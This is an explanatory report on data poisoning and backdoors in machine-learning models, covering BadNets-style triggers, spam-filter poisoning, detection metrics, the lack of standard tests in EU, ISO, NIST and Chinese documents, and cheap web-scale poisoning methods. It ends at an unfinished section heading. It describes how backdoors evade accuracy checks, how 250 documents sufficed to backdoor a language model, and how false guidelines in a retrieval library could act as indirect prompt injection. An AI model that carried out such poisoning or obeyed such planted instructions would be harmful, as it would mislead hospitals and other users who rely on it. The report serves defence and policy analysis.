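# Data poisoning: why there is no standard way to detect or remove it, and what this means for high-stakes AI decisions

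## What data poisoning is, and what a standard for it would contain

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of an AI model's training data to change how the model behaves. A poisoned model may perform badly in general, or it may work normally except on cases the attacker has chosen. As of December 2026, there is no accepted standard for finding out whether a model has been poisoned, even if people rely on it to read medical scans or catch malware. The field has a partly shared vocabulary for the threat and documents on how an organisation should manage it, but no agreed test. Such a test would be a fixed procedure and measurement, usually with a pass mark, that two laboratories could apply to the same model and expect the same result.

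The best evidence for that gap comes from two surveys. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found research results on defences "routinely incomparable" because the field lacks reliable benchmarks. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, the most studied kind of poisoning, and found no framework for evaluating such defences thoroughly. Nothing published since is known to have closed the gap.

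### How altered examples change a model

Take a program that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and its output is ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9; the highest score is the answer. Between the two sits a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters. Nobody sets these by hand. The trainer gathers images with their correct labels, runs them through the network, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and has a computer nudge the parameters until the total error is small. In symbols, training looks for

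Θ* = arg min_Θ Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, zᵢ its label, F_Θ the network with parameters Θ, and L the loss, a number that grows with the distance between answer and label. Every example enters the sum in the same way, whoever supplied it. A person who can add or alter examples therefore has a hand on the parameters.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the classic demonstration, using a digit classifier that was 99.5% accurate when trained on clean data. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In one version, they labelled 1s with the bright pixel as 5s. The trained network still read ordinary 1s correctly but read 1s with the bright pixel as 5s.

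The network can do both because the sum splits into a part for the clean images and a part for the altered ones, and the two parts barely conflict. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner is dark in every clean image, so treating a lit corner as a 5 adds nothing to the clean part of the sum. They also found pattern detectors in the network's first layer that were dedicated to the backdoor. If they had relabelled unaltered 1s as 5s, the clean and relabelled examples would have pulled the same parameters in opposite directions, and the network would have become visibly worse at recognising 1s.

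### What the attacker is after

Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy is called availability poisoning, because it makes the model effectively unavailable. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that a small number of poisoned messages can be enough. Each attack message contained a whole dictionary of English. Once the filter had trained on these messages as spam, it treated everyday words as signs of spam and began to filter out legitimate mail. With 101 such messages added to 10,000 ordinary ones, most users would have been better off without the filter. The equivalent for the digit classifier is a batch of wrong labels spread over all ten digits. Operators can usually notice such an attack because the ordinary performance figures drop.

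Targeted poisoning doesn't change those figures, but it changes the answer on a few chosen inputs, such as one person's handwritten 7 or every 7 with a crossbar. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the customer's spam folder. The contractor doesn't need to tamper with the bid, and instead sends the customer junk mail full of the rival's company and product names. They tested this attack on 20 target messages, and it changed the filter's classification of 60% of them even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target.

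A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present, such as a lit pixel in the corner of an image. The attacker has to act twice, first on the training data and later on the input. (Altering only the input to a sound model is a different attack, called evasion, which has its own literature.) Backdoors are useful to attackers because they are hard to notice. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another, and the error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the untouched network. In some cases it was slightly lower. A customer who tests the network on held-out images finds nothing wrong, because none of those images contains the trigger. In a similar experiment on road signs, with a yellow square as the trigger, average accuracy on unmarked signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%,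 while the network classified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The copies in these experiments had false labels, so a person looking through the data might notice a 1 labeled as a 5. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example still has a correct label. The dictionary messages of 2008 are an example, since they really were spam. Attackers are often limited to this method because they don't control the labels. Outsiders can submit files to a malware database, for instance, but antivirus tools assign the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, though Vassilev and colleagues consider the setting more realistic.

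### Measuring an attack and a defence

The poisoning rate is M/N, where N is the number of training examples and M is the number the attacker has added or altered. If an attacker alters 600 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rate is 1%. The BadNets backdoor that Gu and colleagues tested on MNIST worked at 10%. The rate depends on what you count. In one version of the dictionary attack, the attacker's emails were 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

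The attack success rate is the share of attacked or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It was 99.91% for the backdoor that turns 1s into 5s, the least reliable of the ninety. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered inputs that the model gets right. Researchers testing a defence have to report both, because a defence can also lower the attack success rate by damaging the network so badly that it answers at random.

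Detectors need their own measures, starting with the false positive rate, which is the share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags. When few items are poisoned, even a modest false positive rate can mean that most flagged items are clean. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that a detector gives each of the 60,000 digits a suspicion score, flags everything above a cut-off, and catches 540 of the 600 poisoned images. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 2,970 of the 59,400 clean images, so about 85% of the images it flags are clean.

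ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of cut-off. The curve plots the share of poison caught against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly picked poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The detector whose flagged images were 85% clean could easily have a ROC-AUC of 0.95, so ROC-AUC is no substitute for the false positive rate at the cut-off used in practice.

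All these numbers depend on a threat model, which states what the attacker and the defender each know and can do. In BadNets, the attacker was a contractor whom a customer had hired to train the network. He controlled the whole training process, including settings such as the step size, which Gu and colleagues had to change in some runs for the attack to work. He could not change the network's architecture or see the customer's test images. Someone who can only add images to a public dataset has much less power, so the BadNets success rates may not apply to him. Assumptions about the defender matter as much. According to Abad and colleagues, researchers usually assume that the defender has a set of examples known to be clean, but an organisation that took all its data from one unverified source may not have one.

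An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the poison to pass it. If the defender screens images of digits for stray bright pixels in the corners, the attacker puts the mark somewhere else. A screening tool tested only on marks in the corners could get a perfect score and still miss this attacker's poison.

### Finding poison, removing it, limiting it

"Detection" can mean finding poisoned examples in a dataset or finding a backdoor in a trained model, and a good result on one task is not evidence about the other. Detection in the data normally happens before training, when the defender has, for example, 60,000 labelled images and wants a list of suspicious ones. Detection in the model happens after training, often without access to the data. The defender has a finished network, perhaps a free download, and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. The result applies to the whole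 network, so the false positive rate is the share of clean networks that the detector flags. Measuring that rate requires a collection of networks, some clean and some with backdoors, whereas testing data detection requires a collection of images.

Mitigation means removing poison or limiting its effect. After detecting poison, a defender can delete the suspect images and retrain, or prune the part of the network that responds to the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that work without detection by splitting the data among several networks and taking a vote, so that a few poisoned images can change only a few votes. Some of these are certified defences, training methods with a proof that a stated amount of poison cannot change a given prediction. Other measures aim to keep poison out through access controls and provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed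 it.

Further training on clean data is not a reliable remedy for data poisoning. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored US road-sign network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy still fell from 74.9% to 61.6% when the trigger appeared. A network with no backdoor lost 2.5 points on the same images.

### From spam filters to language models

The history of data poisoning starts with spam filters. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added about a hundred common English words to each spam message in a test collection. When a filter trained on these messages, its precision (the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam) fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. They doubted that the attack would work outside the laboratory, since all the most active spammers would have to cooperate. Vassilev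 and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms, but the 2004 experiment also fits the definition. The dictionary attack followed in 2008. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after Twitter users had sent it hostile messages for less than a day, and spammers sent Gmail millions of messages to try to mistrain its filter. BadNets introduced backdoors in neural networks in 2017, and the first defences appeared a year later. Researchers have since begun to study the poisoning of language models, which train largely on text from the open web. In 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in one.

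### What "standard" can mean

Guide 2, which ISO (2004) published with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the terms standards bodies use for what they produce. ISO confirmed it as current in 2024. The IEC's online dictionary reproduces the definitions, and three of them matter for data poisoning.

Electropedia's *terminology standard* (2013) entry defines such a standard as one "concerned with terms, usually accompanied by their definitions". For poisoning, the NIST report comes closest. It has a glossary and gives each attack a code, so backdoor poisoning is NISTAML.023 whatever an author calls it. But the report is voluntary and meant to inform later standards, and usage still varies.

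A process standard sets requirements that a process must meet to establish its fitness for purpose, according to Electropedia's *process standard* (2013) entry. For the digit classifier, such a standard might require the company to record where its images came from, restrict who can edit them, and name a person who reviews changes. ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026 according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) catalogue entry, and the European draft prEN 18282 are both roughly of this type, although ISO/IEC 27090 aims to inform organisations about threats and is closer to guidance than to a list of requirements. Such documents are useful, but a company could follow every step of a good process and still ship the network that reads lit-corner 1s as 5s, because the process need not include testing for that error.

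A test-method standard sets out how to make that measurement. Under Electropedia's 2013 definition, which uses the official name *testing standard*, it covers test methods and sometimes rules on sampling, statistics and the order of tests. The definition does not require a pass mark, but in practice a buyer or regulator needs one from somewhere to make a decision based on the result.

A test-method standard for a tool that searches the digit images for poison would specify the images, the network and the training settings. It would list the attacks, including clean-label attacks, with a poisoning rate for each, and state what the attacker and the defender know. At least one attack would have to be designed against the tool being tested. The standard would also specify how many runs to make and how to count false positives. It might then set a threshold, for example catching 95% of the poisoned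 images with a false positive rate of no more than 1%, though the field has not agreed on any such figures. A tool that inspects finished networks would need a separate version of the standard, with its own set of clean and backdoored models.

Parts of such a standard exist. Vassilev and colleagues mention promising work on benchmarks, and researchers often reuse one another's datasets and attacks. But Vassilev and colleagues also point out that a defence has to hold against attacks nobody has thought of yet, and that many defences that looked powerful when published were broken soon afterwards. A fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date, so a test-method standard for poisoning, unlike one for the strength of steel, would have to specify who replaces the attacks and how often.

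## What existing standards and official guidance say about poisoning

As of December 2026, no known official document sets a test of this kind for data poisoning. The nearest candidate is prEN 18282, a draft European standard on AI security with a clause called "Poisoning resistance testing". Only the draft's opening pages are free to read, and they don't include that clause.

The table compares the draft with six other documents. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act is law. ISO/IEC 27090 is an international standard, and EN 304 223 is a European standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The other three are the NIST report on attacks and defences, a Chinese national standard for generative AI, and *AI Data Security*, a set of recommendations from US and allied cyber agencies.

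| Document | Binding? | Content on poisoning | Names a method? | Test and pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) (2024) | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it, "where appropriate" | No | No |
| prEN 18282 (draft, May 2026) | No | The same five kinds of measure, plus testing | Text not free to read | Has clauses on testing and acceptance criteria; text not free to read |
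| ISO/IEC 27090 (October 2026) | No | About a page of advice on each threat | Describes ways to detect and mitigate attacks | None known |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (January 2026) | No | Baseline security requirements for the whole life of a system | None known | None known |
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 (March 2025) | No | Classification of attacks, survey of defences | Many, with their weaknesses | No |
| *AI Data Security* (May 2025) | No | Trusted sources, provenance, signatures, anomaly checks | General types only | No |
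| GB/T 45654-2025 (China) | Voluntary in form | Checks on training data, chiefly for unlawful content | Sampling by people and software | Pass marks in its 2024 predecessor, for unlawful content only |

### The duty in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets special rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used for purposes the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must withstand outsiders who try "to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control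 for" attacks on the training data set, as well as model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

Article 15 doesn't define the five verbs. For the maker of the digit classifier, they might mean restricting who can add images, searching the images for stray bright pixels, holding back the release if the search finds any, retraining without the bad images, and having a person check the most important answers. The article also doesn't specify how much of this is enough. Checking 100 of the 60,000 images is a measure to detect poison, and so is running five detection tools on all of them.

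The legislators recognised the measurement problem in Article 15(2), which requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking bodies. The article names accuracy and robustness but covers security only under "any other relevant performance metrics". Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy. A provider could truthfully declare high accuracy for a network with a backdoor, since the backdoors that Gu and colleagues planted hardly changed accuracy on clean images. Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, but without a common test, two providers' statements may not be comparable.

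None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems on the list of uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July, postponed them by sixteen months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for the products, to 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, the delay was due to late standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The lack of standards has therefore helped to delay the duty to deal with poisoning.

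Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the date arrives has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A private clinic could therefore buy a scan-reading system in 2029 whose maker never had to meet Article 15(5). It isn't clear whether retraining on new data, which could introduce new poison, counts as a change of design.

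For regulated products, the Commission must adopt rules by August 2027 on where other EU product law may replace the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 15(5), if that law protects people at least as well. The overall level of protection may not fall, but a maker of medical devices doesn't yet know which legal text will contain its duties on poisoning.

### What the public can see of prEN 18282

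A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and a company that follows it gets a presumption that it has complied with the law. The Commission asks one of three European bodies to write such standards. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21 in June 2021, and prEN 18282 is that committee's attempt to specify what Article 15(5) requires. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

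CEN-CENELEC's draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is more than fifty pages long. Its contents list, introduction, scope and many of the definitions are free to read. DIN (2026), the German standards body, charges at least €149.80 for the rest.

According to the contents list, a provider works through the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks in clauses 6 to 9, then selects measures under clause 10. Clause 10.1 covers data poisoning in about two pages, divided into five parts: "Prevent", "Detect", "Respond", "Resolve" and "Control". Clause 11 covers testing and includes clause 11.4, "Poisoning resistance testing", and clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria".

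The free pages give only the titles of these clauses. They don't show whether the poisoning test specifies any attacks, poisoning rates or measurements, or whether the acceptance criteria are numerical and, if so, whether they are the same for everyone or chosen by each provider. The contents list shows that the clause on adversarial testing has separate parts on choosing attacks, designing tests and stating what the attacker knows. The clause on poisoning tests has no such parts, though its text may still cover those matters.

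According to its public scope statement, the draft "provides objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. An objective criterion need not be a common test with a pass mark. For example, a requirement that the provider record where each image came from is objective because any auditor can check it, but meeting it doesn't show how much poison the images contain.

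Clause 2 states that the draft has no normative references, which are other documents that users must follow to comply. Product standards often use them to bring in a test method from elsewhere. This draft requires no outside test, so any compulsory procedure for testing resistance to poisoning must be in the draft itself.

The introduction also sets out principles for interpreting the rest of the draft. Under Principle 3, techniques for AI security are still developing and "cannot be equally mature or available" for every kind of system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use other measures and justify the choice in its technical documentation. Under Principle 4, some risk will remain, and the draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks".

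Both principles are sensible given how quickly researchers have broken published defences. A standard that made one detection tool compulsory might keep companies running it for years after attackers had learned to get past it. But the freedom in Principle 3 can make it hard for buyers to compare products. One maker of scan readers might search its training images for triggers, while another decides that no suitable search exists and instead keeps stricter records of its data suppliers. Both could document good reasons for their choice, but a hospital still couldn't tell which product was less likely to contain a backdoor unless the acceptance criteria made that clear.

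The shared vocabulary also has limits. The draft's definition of a data poisoning attack includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant looks up treatment guidelines in a document library before it answers. Planting a false guideline in that library is data poisoning under this definition, even though the training data is unchanged. If the false guideline contains hidden instructions to the assistant, the attack also fits the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection. A laboratory that tested only for corrupted training data would miss part of what the draft's definition of poisoning covers.

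Backdoors can come from either data poisoning or model poisoning, which the draft treats separately. It defines model poisoning as deliberate manipulation of things such as a model's parameters, its training process or pre-trained components, and a note mentions backdoors as one result. A downloaded network that already contains a backdoor therefore falls under clause 10.2, on model poisoning, rather than clause 10.1, on data poisoning. The contractor in BadNets altered the images and also adjusted the training settings, which arguably counts as both.

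The definition of "detect" covers any measure intended to identify an attack or an attempted one, and a note mentions monitoring, analysis of the system's behaviour or data, and deviations from normal operation. A weekly check of accuracy figures would meet this definition, even though it would almost certainly miss a backdoor.

The draft does not appear to have progressed since the summer. It entered the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote, on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* catalogue entry. The public comment period ended on 14 July in Lithuania and 15 July in Germany, according to LSD's *prEN 18282* page. The catalogue still shows the enquiry as the current stage, lists the draft as not harmonised and gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. No vote result is known to be public.

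### Two published standards

ISO/IEC 27090 is further along, but it provides guidance rather than requirements. The *ISO/IEC 27090* page on ISO27001security, a website about information security standards, says the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion and model theft. Each threat gets about a page on what it is, the consequences of an attack, and how to detect and mitigate it. Another clause covers how mitigations interact with threats and with one another, and an annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets at risk.

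A security manager can learn from a page that poisoning exists, where in the development process it can happen and what sorts of defence to ask about, but would need more detail to choose among the many defences that researchers have published. The standard has an extensive list of references that readers can use to find this research.

ISO27001security also criticises the standard for largely disregarding threats from inside the organisations that develop and use AI. If that is fair, it is a serious gap for poisoning, because an employee who can edit the training images doesn't need to get past the controls on outside data and may know which checks the company runs. Article 15(5) has a similar limit, since its general duty concerns "unauthorised third parties".

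ETSI announced EN 304 223, a baseline cybersecurity standard for AI, on 15 January 2026. It addresses data poisoning among other risks and sets out 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to secure end of life, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements*. An earlier ETSI specification covered similar topics, but national standards organisations have formally reviewed and approved the new version, which gives it more weight. The standard is for developers, vendors, integrators and operators of AI systems in real use, including those based on deep neural networks and generative AI. ETSI has also planned a technical report applying the principles to generative AI, covering subjects such as deepfakes, confidentiality and copyright.

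The earlier specification grew out of a code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025, which illustrates what a process requirement can do about poison. Developers who train on public data must record how they got it and where it came from because, according to the code, they will probably discover poison only after training, if at all. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. It helps only with poison that someone has reported. For example, if a security researcher reports that someone tampered with a website for two days in March, the developer can look up whether it copied the site on those days.

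This is far from certainty about a particular model. Principle 4 of prEN 18282 states that no set of measures can guarantee safety, which fits the evidence on data poisoning better than a statement by Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee responsible for the ETSI standard. He said the work on that standard meant that "organisations can have full confidence in AI systems" that are secure by design (Help Net Security, *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*), which is too strong a claim for data poisoning.

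### Recommendations from US and allied agencies

The NIST report (AI 100-2 E2025) is the most useful of these documents for learning which defences exist. Vassilev and colleagues describe mitigations for each main type of attack, along with the research behind them and their known weaknesses. But the report contains no requirements for a company to comply with, and it doesn't recommend any single defence as sufficient.

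In a concept paper of August 2025, NIST proposed a series of "overlays" for AI. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a safeguard, such as restricting access to a dataset or logging changes to it. US federal agencies already use the catalogue, so an overlay could affect daily practice more than the report. The five proposed use cases are generative AI assistants, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. An overlay could require an organisation to check its training data, but somebody would still have to specify the test.

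The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It advises organisations that build or use AI systems, and its three main topics are maliciously modified data, the data supply chain and data drift (gradual change in the data a system receives). Much of the advice is about keeping data intact by getting it from reliable sources, tracking its provenance, and using cryptographic hashes and digital signatures.

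A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. If anyone changes even one pixel of an image, its hash changes. A company that computed the hashes of its 60,000 digit images in January can compute them again in June to check whether anyone has changed the files. A digital signature adds proof of who approved a version. Both techniques are well understood, and they would keep an intruder from replacing stored images unnoticed. But they can't show whether the images were sound in January. If a supplier had already poisoned some of them, the hashes would still match in June as long as nobody had changed the files since.

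For that case, the agencies advise organisations to look for anomalies before training and remove suspicious data points. This is reasonable advice, but the agencies don't specify a particular tool, a cut-off, a false positive rate or which attacks the tool should catch.

### China's numerical limits

China has gone further than the others in setting numerical criteria for training data. GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, and a companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers the security of data for pre-training and fine-tuning. Both took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so neither is compulsory in itself.

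GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. TC260-003 does set pass marks for training data. A company may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or harmful. The company must also have people review at least 4,000 items drawn at random from its whole training set, and at least 96% of those items must pass. When software does the checking, the sample must be at least 10% of the data and 98% must pass.

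This is a real test with a procedure, a sample size and a threshold, but it measures the wrong thing for poisoning. Take a training set of 10 million documents that includes 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in the UK AI Security Institute's joint experiment of 2025. The expected number of poisoned documents in a random sample of 4,000 is

4,000 × 250 / 10,000,000 = 0.1

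so there is about a 90% chance that the reviewers would not see a single one. If they did see one, they might not recognise it, since a poisoned document need not contain anything unlawful. And the set could pass with 160 unacceptable items in the sample. A 5% limit works for content whose harm grows with its quantity. The poisoning rate in this example is 0.0025%, one two-thousandth of that limit. No numerical limit on poisoned examples is known in any of the three Chinese documents.

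### How consensus sets the pace

Standards bodies work by consensus. Guide 2, the ISO and IEC document that defines the different kinds of standard, describes consensus as general agreement in which no important interested group remains opposed on a matter of substance. Agreement need not be unanimous, but the drafters have to consider every party's views and try to reconcile them. According to a presentation from the Council of the EU, participants in JTC 21 come from more than 20 countries, include large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs, and agree on the content collectively.

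ISO/IEC 27090 took four years, even though it only gives advice and sets no thresholds that members would have had to agree on. The committee began in 2022 and circulated a draft in April 2025. The comment period in Germany ran until 9 July 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) page. The final draft followed on 12 March 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* entry, and the standard was published in October. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post from shortly before publication, said that ISO standards usually take three years or more and that AI risks and controls change daily.

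The delay matters more for poisoning than for most subjects, because any fixed list of attacks soon goes out of date. An attack published in August 2025 would have missed the comment period for ISO/IEC 27090 and might not be covered until the next edition. A single agency can move faster, as NIST did when it published editions of its report in January 2024 and March 2025. But NIST didn't have to settle requirements that companies in dozens of countries would accept, so its report has less authority there.

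Bureaucracy only partly explains the slow pace of standards work. A pass mark for poisoning would determine which products could claim to meet the standard, so companies, regulators and consumer groups have good reasons to argue about it. They would also have little shared evidence to draw on, and some might reasonably think it too early to set a figure at all.

The European Commission first requested AI standards in 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, according to its later request. The project record for EN 18282 at DIN, Germany's standards body, starts in November 2024. The draft was due to go to enquiry by 27 August 2025 but went more than eight months late, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue.

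By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had decided to speed up the development of the main AI standards so that they would be ready by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measures "exceptional and temporary". A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. If the enquiry on a draft was positive, the bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version.

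These measures save months, but the last one could leave a known gap in a standard on poisoning. If a national body pointed out during the enquiry that a test left out clean-label attacks, but enough other members voted in favour anyway, the first edition would appear without a correction. Companies would then test against it, and could truthfully say they had followed the standard, until a new edition came out. CEN-CENELEC did say the committee would start preparing the next version immediately after publication.

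The speed has also raised questions about openness. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop harmonised standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Free access to the draft would also make it easier for independent researchers to look for weaknesses in its poisoning test.

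One standard, EN 18286, has already gone from enquiry to legal effect, in just under a year. It specifies a quality management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to make sure it complies with the AI Act. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the twelve-week enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. The bodies approved the standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

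At the same pace, prEN 18282 would become a harmonised standard in about May 2027. Providers would then have about seven months before Article 15(5) first applies to carry out whatever poisoning tests clause 11.4 turns out to require. A model in training by then may have already processed its data before anyone who had not paid to read the text knew what the tests were.

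## How public datasets let poison in, and how little is enough

*AI Data Security* advises organisations to get their data from reliable sources. Developers of large AI models can follow that advice only in part, because no source that people have checked is big enough. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text, and it generally improves with more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would take about 1,500 years to read them.

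Developers therefore turn to the public web, usually through Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of pages. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training set for language models, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). A single poisoned page in the archive can end up in all three sets and in every model trained on them. Developers filter the pages, but mainly for language, repetition and writing quality.

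Smaller image datasets are also often built from the largest ones. Two of these, LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset, each take almost all their images from a single larger dataset. Faults in a trained model can also carry over when it is retrained. In BadNets, a backdoor in a US road-sign network still caused errors after the network was retrained on clean Swedish signs. A hospital that downloads a language model and trains it further on its own carefully checked records has checked only a tiny part of the model's training data.

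Developers have accepted this partly because random errors in training data do little harm to neural networks. These errors push the parameters in many directions and largely cancel out, while an attacker's examples all push the same way.

### Two ways to change a public dataset

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider with little money could do so.

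The first attack exploits the fact that many image datasets are lists of web addresses, not collections of images. LAION-5B, for instance, lists five billion addresses with a caption for each. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copying them would raise copyright and privacy problems, so each user downloads them from the original websites, perhaps years after the list was compiled. In the meantime, both the images and the website's owner can change, because people lease domain names and anyone can take over a name whose lease has lapsed. Carlini and colleagues called this attack split-view poisoning because the compiler and the later user see different things at the same address.

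For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed. Lapsed domains had hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, but only 0.29% of those in a LAION collection from 2022. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of compiling, $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

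To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of an image. After applying strict rules to exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, without changing the captions. In 60% of trials, the trained model misclassified the image they had targeted.

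They also checked whether someone had already done this by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. The search covered only part of the larger dataset and stopped in August 2022, so it is weak evidence about what has happened since.

The second method, frontrunning, works on sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. If a false edit is live when the copying software reaches the article, it stays in that copy even after volunteers undo it. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. They compared those predictions with how long past vandalism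 had survived and estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

The researchers estimated these percentages from old edit records and made no edits themselves. Wikipedia would probably notice and block anyone who tried to vandalise hundreds of thousands of articles in a day. The estimate is more worrying if an attacker needs to change only a few hundred.

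Carlini and colleagues proposed a fix for each problem. For split-view poisoning, the compiler publishes a hash of every original image, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets had adopted this by the 2024 version of the paper. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But adoption has been patchy. Two older face datasets had included hashes from early on, but most download scripts never checked them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

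Rejecting images that don't match their original hashes also shrinks the dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who required a match would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, most of which had probably just been resized or compressed. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

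For frontrunning, Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a full day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an attacker who edited articles at random would miss in about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of cases. Wikipedia could also hold each copy back for a day and apply its moderators' corrections before release. That would raise the share of malicious edits caught from about 50%, with a five-minute wait, to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the schedule.

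Neither fix does much for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderators to correct it.

### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

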